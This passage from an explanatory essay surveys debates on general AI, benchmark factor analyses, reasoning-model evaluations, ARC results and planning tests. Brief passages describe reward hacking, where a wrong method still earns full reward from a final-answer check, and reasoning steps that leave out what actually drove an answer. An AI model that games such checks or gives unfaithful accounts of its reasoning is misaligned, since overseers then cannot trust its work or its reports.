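| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. Exactly two functions fit any given pair of first two values, and they differ in the third value. Any guess is right for one function and wrong for the other, so every learner averages 50%. A learner that guesses at random, saying "yes" with probability *q*, is right with probability *q* for one function and 1 − *q* for the other, which also averages 50%.

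The proof depends on giving all eight functions equal weight. If the third value instead matched the second three times out of four, the learner that repeats the second value would be right 75% of the time and the one that reverses it 25%. For Chollet, the central message is that learning from data requires assumptions about the data.

Equal weighting is a strange assumption about the real world. With 20 inputs there are more than a million yes-or-no functions, and most of them look like a series of coin tosses. Chollet points out that the problems in our universe are not a uniform sample, because the laws of physics make it a specialized environment. Objects persist, nearby places tend to be alike, and the same causes have the same effects, so one learner can exploit these regularities in many different tasks. Legg and Hutter's weights are also far from uniform, which is why their crude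 table-keeping learner can beat an agent that acts at random. The theorem rules out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, but it leaves open how much a single method could do in the real world.

### Whether people are general

In 2026 the theorem became part of an argument against general AI as a goal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, include Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

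1. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world, and people are poor at many tasks outside that range. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer. Some animals find their way by echoes, which people cannot do well.
2. People seem general only because they define generality by the tasks that people can do, and then hold themselves up as the model of it.
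3. No learning method is best for every problem, and every real system has limited energy, time and memory. If a system spreads its resources over an infinite number of tasks, the share for each one approaches zero.
4. A system that concentrates on one task can therefore usually outperform one that must also cover unrelated tasks. Training on several tasks at once can even harm performance when they compete for the same parts of a network, an effect called negative transfer.
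5. A system does not have to be general to be useful, as people themselves demonstrate.

They conclude that researchers should build the strongest specialists they can and join them where necessary. The goal would be what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which could learn to outperform people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new.

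The example of Carlsen shows that human skill has a limit, but generality is about range. Carlsen can also drive, cook and learn a language, and AlphaZero can do none of these. Chollet has better evidence for the first premise. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple mechanical rule at finding the longest route. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but not in four. Chollet compares the mind to the body, which can climb Everest and play basketball although it evolved for neither, but could not survive in most of the universe. He still calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense".

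Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to LeCun's view in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, they replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They held that the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. In their view, the brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data.

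Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time, memory or attention. They doubt it is obvious that brains are even roughly equivalent to Turing machines. Even if they are, the paper argues, real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they cannot perceive what they are missing. This seems a good answer to the point about Turing machines, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also carry out any computation, and nobody calls a laptop with no software intelligent for that reason. But the distinction between general and universal intelligence still holds, because general AI only has to cover about the human range of tasks.

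The third premise is also weaker than it appears. No Free Lunch is about averages over all problems, but real tasks share structure. Limited resources are a more serious constraint, but we need experiments to find out how much a system loses by covering several tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, and Fujita's networks lost little by learning three board games together. In Goldfeder and colleagues' own example, predicting the shapes of proteins probably has little in common with folding laundry, and a specialist may well do better at each, but reading a contract and drafting a letter about it have much in common.

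Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" and expect specialized parts to perform the tasks, yet they set a higher target than the one they reject. A system that could learn to exceed people at every human task would easily count as general AI. Their measure also needs something like Chollet's correction for prior knowledge, because a system with undisclosed training on a task would otherwise seem to learn it at once. They leave open which tasks count as useful, so they still have to choose a range of tasks, as everyone else does.

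### Joining specialists together

If specialized systems are usually better at their own tasks, a large enough collection of them might cover the human range of tasks without any single general model. The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each provide a bounded service, such as translation or engineering design. The services would include developing new ones, so the collection could keep extending its range. On this view, general ability does not have to belong to one agent with its own goals.

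Whether such a collection would be general AI depends partly on where one draws its boundary. Legg and Hutter put no limits on what happens inside an agent, so three specialists and a program that passes each task to the right one can count as a single agent. In the toy example, three specialists that were each perfect in one environment would together score 0.875, far more than the generalist's 0.525. But the program that assigns the tasks would first have to recognize from the observations alone which environment it was in. This is easy with chess and translation. When a restaurant's takings fall, it may be unclear whether the problem calls for an accountant, a cook or a plumber, and working that out is a large part of the job.

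A fixed collection would score much lower on Chollet's measure. The specialists' skills would count as priors, and the collection would get no credit for a task that none of them could learn. It would score higher if it included a service that could build new services from a modest amount of experience. Kriuk's question about narrowness, whether a person has to alter the system when a new kind of task comes up, leads to the same conclusion. If engineers have to commission each new service, the generality comes from them. But there is little reason to deny that a collection is general merely because its parts are not, if it can detect which services are missing and build them itself.

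Separate services also have trouble sharing what they learn. When a translation service learns a new technical term, the service that writes reports doesn't learn it unless somebody has arranged for the two to share terms. Goldfeder and colleagues want engineers to design this coordination deliberately. They also note that some large models already send each input to specialized subsets of their parameters, and they treat this as evidence that specialization works better. It is equally evidence that one trained model can contain specialists and learn how to use them, in which case a general model differs from a collection of specialists only in degree.

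### A common factor in benchmark scores

If one model can contain many specialists, its skills might rise and fall together or independently. *AI Cartography* (2026), a study of how AI benchmarks relate to one another, describes the two extremes. Each benchmark could measure a separate ability, so that a model's mathematics score would not help predict its instruction-following score, or a single general ability could account for everything the scores have in common.

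Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. To look for such a factor, researchers often calculate the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between individuals. With five tests, this sum would capture about 20% of the variation if the tests were unrelated and all of it if they were perfectly correlated. In people, the figure is usually between 40% and 60%.

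Language models' test scores share a stronger common factor than people's do. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) gathered published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science, a single factor captured 90% of the variation. Some of this arises because newer models are better at everything, but the figure was still 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% in a larger sample of 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

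Some analyses have found more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. These factors were still related, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. The paper also describes a later analysis that found one factor common to every benchmark and a second for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The number of factors depends on the models and tests in the sample, but positive correlations appear throughout.

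Krakauer also argues that the common factor has been breaking up. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among those released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. The drop may also have occurred because the newest models were close to full marks on some of the tests, which leaves little variation to analyse. When he added models to one growing sample instead of splitting them by period, the common factor continued to account for more than 90% of the variation on the same four benchmarks.

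His other evidence for hidden specialization is mixed. After removing the common factor from the five main benchmarks, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But when five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, as these did, removing it mathematically produces an average of about −0.25. The pattern of correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, so a model may lean towards hard reasoning or towards fluent execution of familiar procedures, though these leanings are small compared with the common factor.

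A common factor can appear without a common ability, because larger models with more training data tend to improve at many things at once. In the analysis of 29 models, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Most language models also learn from much of the same internet text. Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Some treat *g* as a real cause, such as the speed of the brain, while others treat it as a summary of many overlapping processes. The *Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* concludes that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing and so add little to one another.

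The factor also does not measure range. It describes how scores vary together on a chosen set of tests, nearly all of which consist of questions that a model can answer in text or code. Chollet's comparison with physical fitness applies here. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so a general factor of fitness would appear in their results, but it would not mean that the fittest of them could breathe under water. If the benchmarks had included Go and the systems had included KataGo, the common factor would have been weaker, even though the language models were the same.

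The correlations do bear on the claim that breadth must reduce skill. If negative transfer were severe among these tasks, the models that did best in mathematics should often have done worse in programming or general knowledge, but they usually did better. Goldfeder and colleagues, however, compare a specialist and a generalist with the same resources, and the best models in these samples probably had more resources of every kind, so the correlations are not a fair test of their argument. Still, developers have been able to add resources, and doing so has improved performance on many tasks together.

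## Reasoning and the step from known cases to new ones

Reasoning is drawing conclusions from information one already has. It has three main forms. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If the library closes on every public holiday, and tomorrow is one, it will be closed tomorrow. Induction extends a pattern from known cases to a new one. A commuter whose train has been late on each of the last ten Mondays expects it to be late next Monday. Abduction infers the explanation that best fits the evidence. If the road and the roofs of the parked cars are all wet in the morning, it probably rained overnight, because a street-cleaning lorry would have wetted only the road.

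Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. A train that has been late every Monday may run on time next Monday, so induction can fail, as can abduction if we infer rain from wet cars that somebody hosed down. The terms also vary between fields. Case and Danger point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that computer scientists often say "induction" for working out the theory that best explains the data, which philosophers call abduction.

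### Telling reasoning apart from recall

A correct answer does not show how a system reached it. A pupil who says 12 × 12 is 144 may have multiplied or remembered the answer. Another may see the word "discount" and multiply by a percentage out of habit, without checking that the discount applies. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) therefore define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. The word "novel" excludes both remembered solutions and imitations of steps the system has seen before.

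Researchers can test for this with new problems whose answers cannot be in the training data. They can also reword a familiar problem, changing names and numbers or adding an irrelevant detail while keeping the logic the same. Or they can make the problem longer, since anyone who understands long multiplication can multiply bigger numbers, though more slowly.

The results still need interpretation because problems differ in how new they are, from new numbers to a new structure or a wholly new subject. Small errors also accumulate in long problems. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, even if it knows the procedure perfectly.

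### How reasoning models work

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, doing a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all the work within that computation. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation and somewhere to keep partial results. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this extra memory lets language models solve kinds of problems they otherwise could not.

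One of the problems in *GSM-Symbolic* concerns a phone call from a hotel room. The call costs $0.60 a minute, dropping to $0.50 after 10 minutes and $0.30 after 25 minutes. If the bill comes to more than $10, the guest gets 25% off. To price a 60-minute call, a reasoning model might write:

1. The first 10 minutes cost 10 × $0.60 = $6.00.
2. The next 15 minutes cost 15 × $0.50 = $7.50.
3. The last 35 minutes cost 35 × $0.30 = $10.50.
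4. The total is $24.00, which is more than $10, so the discount applies.
5. The guest pays 0.75 × $24.00 = $18.00.

Each line needs only a small calculation, and the model can read the earlier lines as it writes the next one.

Developers improve these steps with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. They choose problems with answers that a program can check. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward, *r*, of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then calculates

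advantage = (*r* − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal, so developers need problems that the model solves some of the time.

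The program checks only the final number. A model that left out the discount and charged all 60 minutes at $0.30 would also get $18 and earn the full reward. Over many varied problems, a bad method fails more often than a good one, so training still favours good methods on average. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) notes that the openly released model DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, through training on checkable answers.

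A developer can also use more computation when the model answers, by letting it write more or try several times. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Reinforcement learning may therefore teach no new reasoning and only make a model produce reliably what it could already produce occasionally. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by giving reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts the same total number of tokens. On MATH-500, an established set of mathematics problems, the ordinary models found about as many solutions as the reasoning models. On moderately difficult logic puzzles, the reasoning models found more, so the training seems to add something beyond reliability.

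Mathematics competitions are useful tests because the problems are new each year and usually have checkable answers. Older competitions are less useful because models may have trained on the questions. This may explain why Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, although people did better. ARC Prize (2025), which runs contests on Chollet's ARC puzzles, counted a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad among the achievements of reasoning systems. FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished research-level problems, also relies on answers that a program can check.

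### School arithmetic with the details changed

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tests how rewording questions affects models' answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models. They also made versions with extra clauses, such as the discount in the hotel problem, and versions with a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

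| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one question with an irrelevant detail, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Models still made this kind of mistake after seeing eight worked examples of the same question without the irrelevant detail.

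Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that language models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce steps from their training data. The results for new names and numbers support this only weakly, because the stronger models' scores dropped little, and the researchers acknowledge that these drops are not statistically significant under a test their critics prefer. The results for irrelevant details are much better evidence, since even o1-preview lost almost 19 points. But when the problems gained extra relevant clauses, o1-preview lost almost no accuracy while the small models collapsed, so even in 2024 the results did not justify a conclusion about language models in general.

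### Puzzles of increasing length

*The Illusion of Thinking* tested longer problems. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it for any number of discs, *N*. The player moves the top *N* − 1 discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, then moves the *N* − 1 discs on top of it. This takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

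Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times at each size, mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it started to write less, although it had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution procedure did not help, which is surprising because following a procedure should be easier than discovering one.

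*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the models had reached the limit on how much they could write. It estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, so 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 discs about 82,000, which is over the limit. If a model had to repeat its whole list of moves at every step, even seven discs would be too many. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs, but answered that the models made mistakes long before they reached the limit. With eight discs, the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255.

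That answers the point about space, but the models may still have been following the right procedure and made occasional errors. A model that gets 1% of its moves wrong will make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average, however long the puzzle is. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random choices between tokens caused the failures, and found that DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight discs with the randomness turned off. But a model can make errors without randomness. Failures on shorter puzzles are harder to explain by occasional errors, and models also failed at River Crossing with only 11 moves.

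In River Crossing, actors and their agents must share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The original experiment included unsolvable cases, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which Shojaee and colleagues later dropped. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment with only solvable cases, running each one 10 times. The model it tested had little difficulty with 100 pairs and a boat for four, a case that can be solved in 197 crossings by repeatedly sending two pairs across and bringing one back. The hardest cases had just four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such simple repetition works.

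Long solutions alone therefore do not make these models fail. The models had more trouble when they had to search for a solution under tight constraints, or carry out an exact procedure for hundreds of steps without writing a program to do it. An agent that can run code avoids the second problem, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi takes only a few lines. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools, which is a sensible way to study what a model can do unaided. But people also use paper and computers for long calculations, and we don't usually take that as evidence that they cannot reason.

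### The ARC puzzles

Both Apple studies tested models now long out of date, on familiar kinds of puzzles and sums. The ARC puzzles are a better test of how models handle new problems, and ARC Prize has tested models on them up to November 2026. Each puzzle has two to six worked examples, which show a coloured grid before and after a change. The solver has to make the same kind of change to another grid. Case and Danger explain that every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing rules does not help, but that all the rules use ideas nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness.

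In one puzzle, each "before" grid is a four-by-four square of colours with a few blank cells. In each "after" grid, the blanks are filled so that each of the four colours appears once in every row and column, as in a small sudoku. Noticing this rule takes abduction, while filling in the last grid takes deduction, since a row that already has red, blue and green can only be missing yellow.

Chollet published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. It leaves out puzzles that a computer could solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. Most people tested could solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

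Machines did much worse on the second set at first. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best score among the 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest was 24%. The teams had to use limited hardware, but even the best commercial model that December, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 37.6%. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by adding what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop, which increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

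In a typical refinement loop, a model writes a program meant to turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. The harness runs the program on the examples and shows the model where the output is wrong, and the model revises the program until every output matches. This works well because the examples let the system check a rule before using it. But more than one rule can fit the examples, as with the number series 2, 4, 6, 8.

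By November 2026 the strongest models had almost finished both sets. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| 15 October | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7% | 1.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
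| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| 20 November | Inkling 2 Mini | 84.5% | 49.3% |

Ten models score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the top models. ARC-AGI-2 still separates them from weaker models, some of which solve almost none of its tasks.

Contest entrants caught up as well. On 4 December, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%, the Grand Prize threshold, on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that his system ran offline on hidden puzzles, so it could not use a larger commercial model.

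Another entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). Several agents separately write and test programs for each puzzle, and another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry uses an open language model with 176 billion adjustable numbers. Frieder removed parts of the network and stored the remaining numbers less precisely so that the model could run on four modest graphics processors. Frieder attributes the score to the combination of many such choices.

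These scores are strong evidence that machines can find and apply unfamiliar rules, because the contest puzzles were secret, but the systems had seen the puzzle format before. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, it sent the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's written steps still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct ARC colours. ARC Prize concluded that the training data contained plenty of ARC material and that this was helping, though it could not tell how much. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* likewise attributes the rising scores to heavy optimization by AI laboratories.

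Systems that can do little else have also made progress on ARC. Case and Danger's AlexNot, which contains no neural network, searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of ordinary computing time per puzzle. Faisal reports that a neural network with only 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A specialist system can therefore score high on ARC. A high score is better evidence of generality in a language model that can also do mathematics and write software, because nobody built that model only for ARC.

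### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A reasoning model's written steps look like an explanation of its answer. Researchers call the steps faithful if they describe what actually led to the answer. Steps that contribute to the answer may still not be fully faithful, because they can leave out something else that contributed.

There is good evidence that they contribute. Reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts on medium-sized puzzles even with the same number of tokens, and in the kiwi problem the mistaken subtraction led directly to the wrong total. But models also write a great deal they do not need. On the sudoku-like puzzle above, ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. On easy puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote down the correct solution early and then kept exploring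 wrong ones.

A researcher can check a model's written steps for omissions by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but the steps never mention it, they have left out a real cause. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier findings of mismatches between models' written thoughts and their final answers. Such mismatches are unsurprising, because rewarding the final answer does not train a model to describe accurately how it reached that answer. The steps are still useful evidence of what a model considered, though weaker evidence of what it did not consider. Gemini's steps, for example, showed a familiarity with ARC that its score alone would not have revealed.

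### Pictures and answers that nobody can check

People see ARC puzzles as pictures, but ARC Prize's standard test for language models presents each grid as rows of numbers. A model that scores 95% on this test has shown it can find rules in arrays of numbers. Finding a rule in a photograph or drawing also requires picking out the objects and deciding which of their features matter, and much of that is already done in the numerical version.

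A more serious limit comes from the training method. In December 2025 ARC Prize judged that reasoning systems could reliably automate a kind of task if the underlying model knew enough about the subject and there was a way to check the result. It found the dependence on knowledge strange, because people can reason about subjects they know little about. The need for checking affects much ordinary work. A restaurant owner deciding whether to open a second branch will not know for years whether the decision was right, and even then the result will depend partly on the weather, the rent and the competition. No program can score several attempts at that decision. Developers can ask people or another model to grade the arguments, but training then rewards arguments that convince the graders, even if the arguments are wrong.

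## Planning and the choice of actions in advance

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions in advance by predicting what each one will lead to. For example, a restaurant owner who decides to open a second branch needs a lease before she can fit out a kitchen, and if she hires the cooks first, she will pay them for months before they have any work to do.

AI researchers describe a planning problem using states, actions and a goal. A state is the situation at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The goal is a condition that the final state must meet. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris with a package for London. Driving there has the precondition that a route connects the two cities, and its effect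 is that the truck is in London.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning problem as a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a starting state *s*₀, a set of goal states *G*, and a function γ. γ(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*, and it is undefined if *s* does not meet the action's preconditions. A plan is valid if γ is defined at every step and the last state belongs to *G*. A program can check this one action at a time and reject any plan that contains an impossible step, even if the plan reads well.

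### Subgoals that interfere

Researchers have long used a toy problem called Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges blocks on a table. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) gives the usual rules. The planner can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it, and can lift only one block at a time. If we treat lifting a block and setting it down as a single move, the move mainly requires that nothing is on top of the block being moved or the block it will be placed on.

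Suppose block C stands on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A simple planner might achieve these two subgoals one after the other.

If it starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It now needs to put B on C, but A is standing on B, so it has to take A off again and undo the first subgoal. If it starts with B on C, a single move is enough. But A is then at the bottom of the pile, and the planner must take the pile apart to get A out. The shortest plan works on both subgoals at once:

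1. Move C to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

The first move prepares for A on B, the second achieves B on C, and the third completes A on B. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. It causes trouble for any method that removes one difference at a time, as the General Problem Solver did. Counting completed subgoals doesn't help either, because moving B onto C completes one immediately, while the correct first move completes none.

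### The size of the search

A planner could avoid the trap by trying every sequence of moves. If each state allows *b* actions (the branching factor) and the plan is *d* actions long (the depth), there are about *b*ᵈ sequences to try. The three-block problem starts with three legal moves (C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C), so a search three moves deep has roughly 3³, or 27, sequences. With ten actions per state and a depth of 20, there are about 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all.

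Many sequences of actions lead to the same state, so a planner saves work by recording the states it has already reached. The number of possible arrangements grows from 13 with three blocks to about 59 million with ten.

Subgoals reduce the search much more. Splitting the 20-step plan into four stretches of five steps leaves 10⁵ sequences to try in each stretch, or 400,000 in all. This fails if later stretches undo earlier ones, as happens with the three blocks. Classical planners, which search for a plan from a formal description of the problem, therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising states first.

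### Language models and PlanBench

A language model can also write a plan as text, without a separate search program. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built a set of tests for this, and *PlanBench* (2022) reports that even GPT-4 fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that, as of September 2024, the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of 600 block-stacking problems with three to five blocks. When the researchers renamed the actions and relations but left the problems otherwise unchanged, no ordinary model reached 5%, which was good evidence that those models relied on familiar wording. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names.

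o1-preview did much worse on larger problems, solving 23.6% of those that needed at least 20 steps. On 100 unsolvable problems, it correctly reported that no plan existed in 27 cases and wrote a full but invalid plan in 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems under every naming scheme in about a quarter of a second each. Valmeekam and colleagues paid about $42 per 100 problems to run o1-preview.

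Most of this no longer holds for models released since then. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave the language models no tools and checked every plan with a program. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

| System | Problems solved, ordinary names | Problems solved, random names |
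|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognized a domain despite the random names, which may have helped it. But it never recognized four of the eight domains, and in those it solved 134 problems, compared with 141 under the ordinary names. Familiar wording therefore explains little of its success. Its results varied between domains. For example, it solved 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while the best classical planner solved 34.

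Its written reasoning also shows how it handled interfering subgoals. In Blocksworld it often moved every block to the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This method always works and needs almost no search, but it can take apart a tower that was already nearly right. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) points out that counting valid plans reveals little about how good the plans are or how a model found them. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

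Recent models also differ in how well they plan unaided. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash by itself solved about 97% of the problems in four PlanBench sets. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but solved every problem in three of the sets when the researchers' system had it use PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems.

### Acting without knowing the rules

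In all these tests, the planner receives γ and *G* at the start. These specify what every action does and what the goal is, so the planner only has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Outside such tests, an agent often has to check the current state as it acts.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared two situations. In one, a model read a full description of the problem and wrote out its plan. In the other, it worked as an agent that could look up the rules, the goal and the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt. The best success rate on solvable problems fell from 78% in the first situation to 40% in the second, even though an agent could look everything up, write the same plan and carry it out. The agents changed the state far more often than they checked it, and most failures came from actions whose preconditions did not hold. The models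 included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is now old, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do.

Those agents could still look up the rules. Planning is harder when nobody supplies γ or *G*, as when a person picks up an unfamiliar video game without its manual. Each action then both changes the state and reveals something about the rules, so a sensible player may press a button that brings her no closer to winning just to see what it does.

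### World models

An agent that has to discover the rules needs its own substitute for γ. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will follow from an action. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sets out LeCun's design for a machine built around one. It has six modules, and it would choose an action roughly as follows:

1. A configurator prepares the other modules for the task.
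2. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
3. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
4. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
5. A cost module gives those states a number that is higher the worse they are, and the actor changes its sequence to reduce the total.
6. The machine carries out only the first action, then looks again and repeats the process.

The sixth module, a short-term memory, stores the current and predicted states and their costs. LeCun also wants the machine to plan at several levels. A cook making crêpes first decides to mix the ingredients and then fry the batter, and each step becomes a subgoal for planning hand movements in more detail.

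The world model would ignore irrelevant details, much as a driver has to anticipate what the other cars will do but can ignore the leaves on the trees. LeCun's proposed method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each of two consecutive stretches of video into a compact list of numbers and learns to predict the second list from the first. Training must also keep the lists informative, or the system could make prediction trivial by turning every video into the same list.

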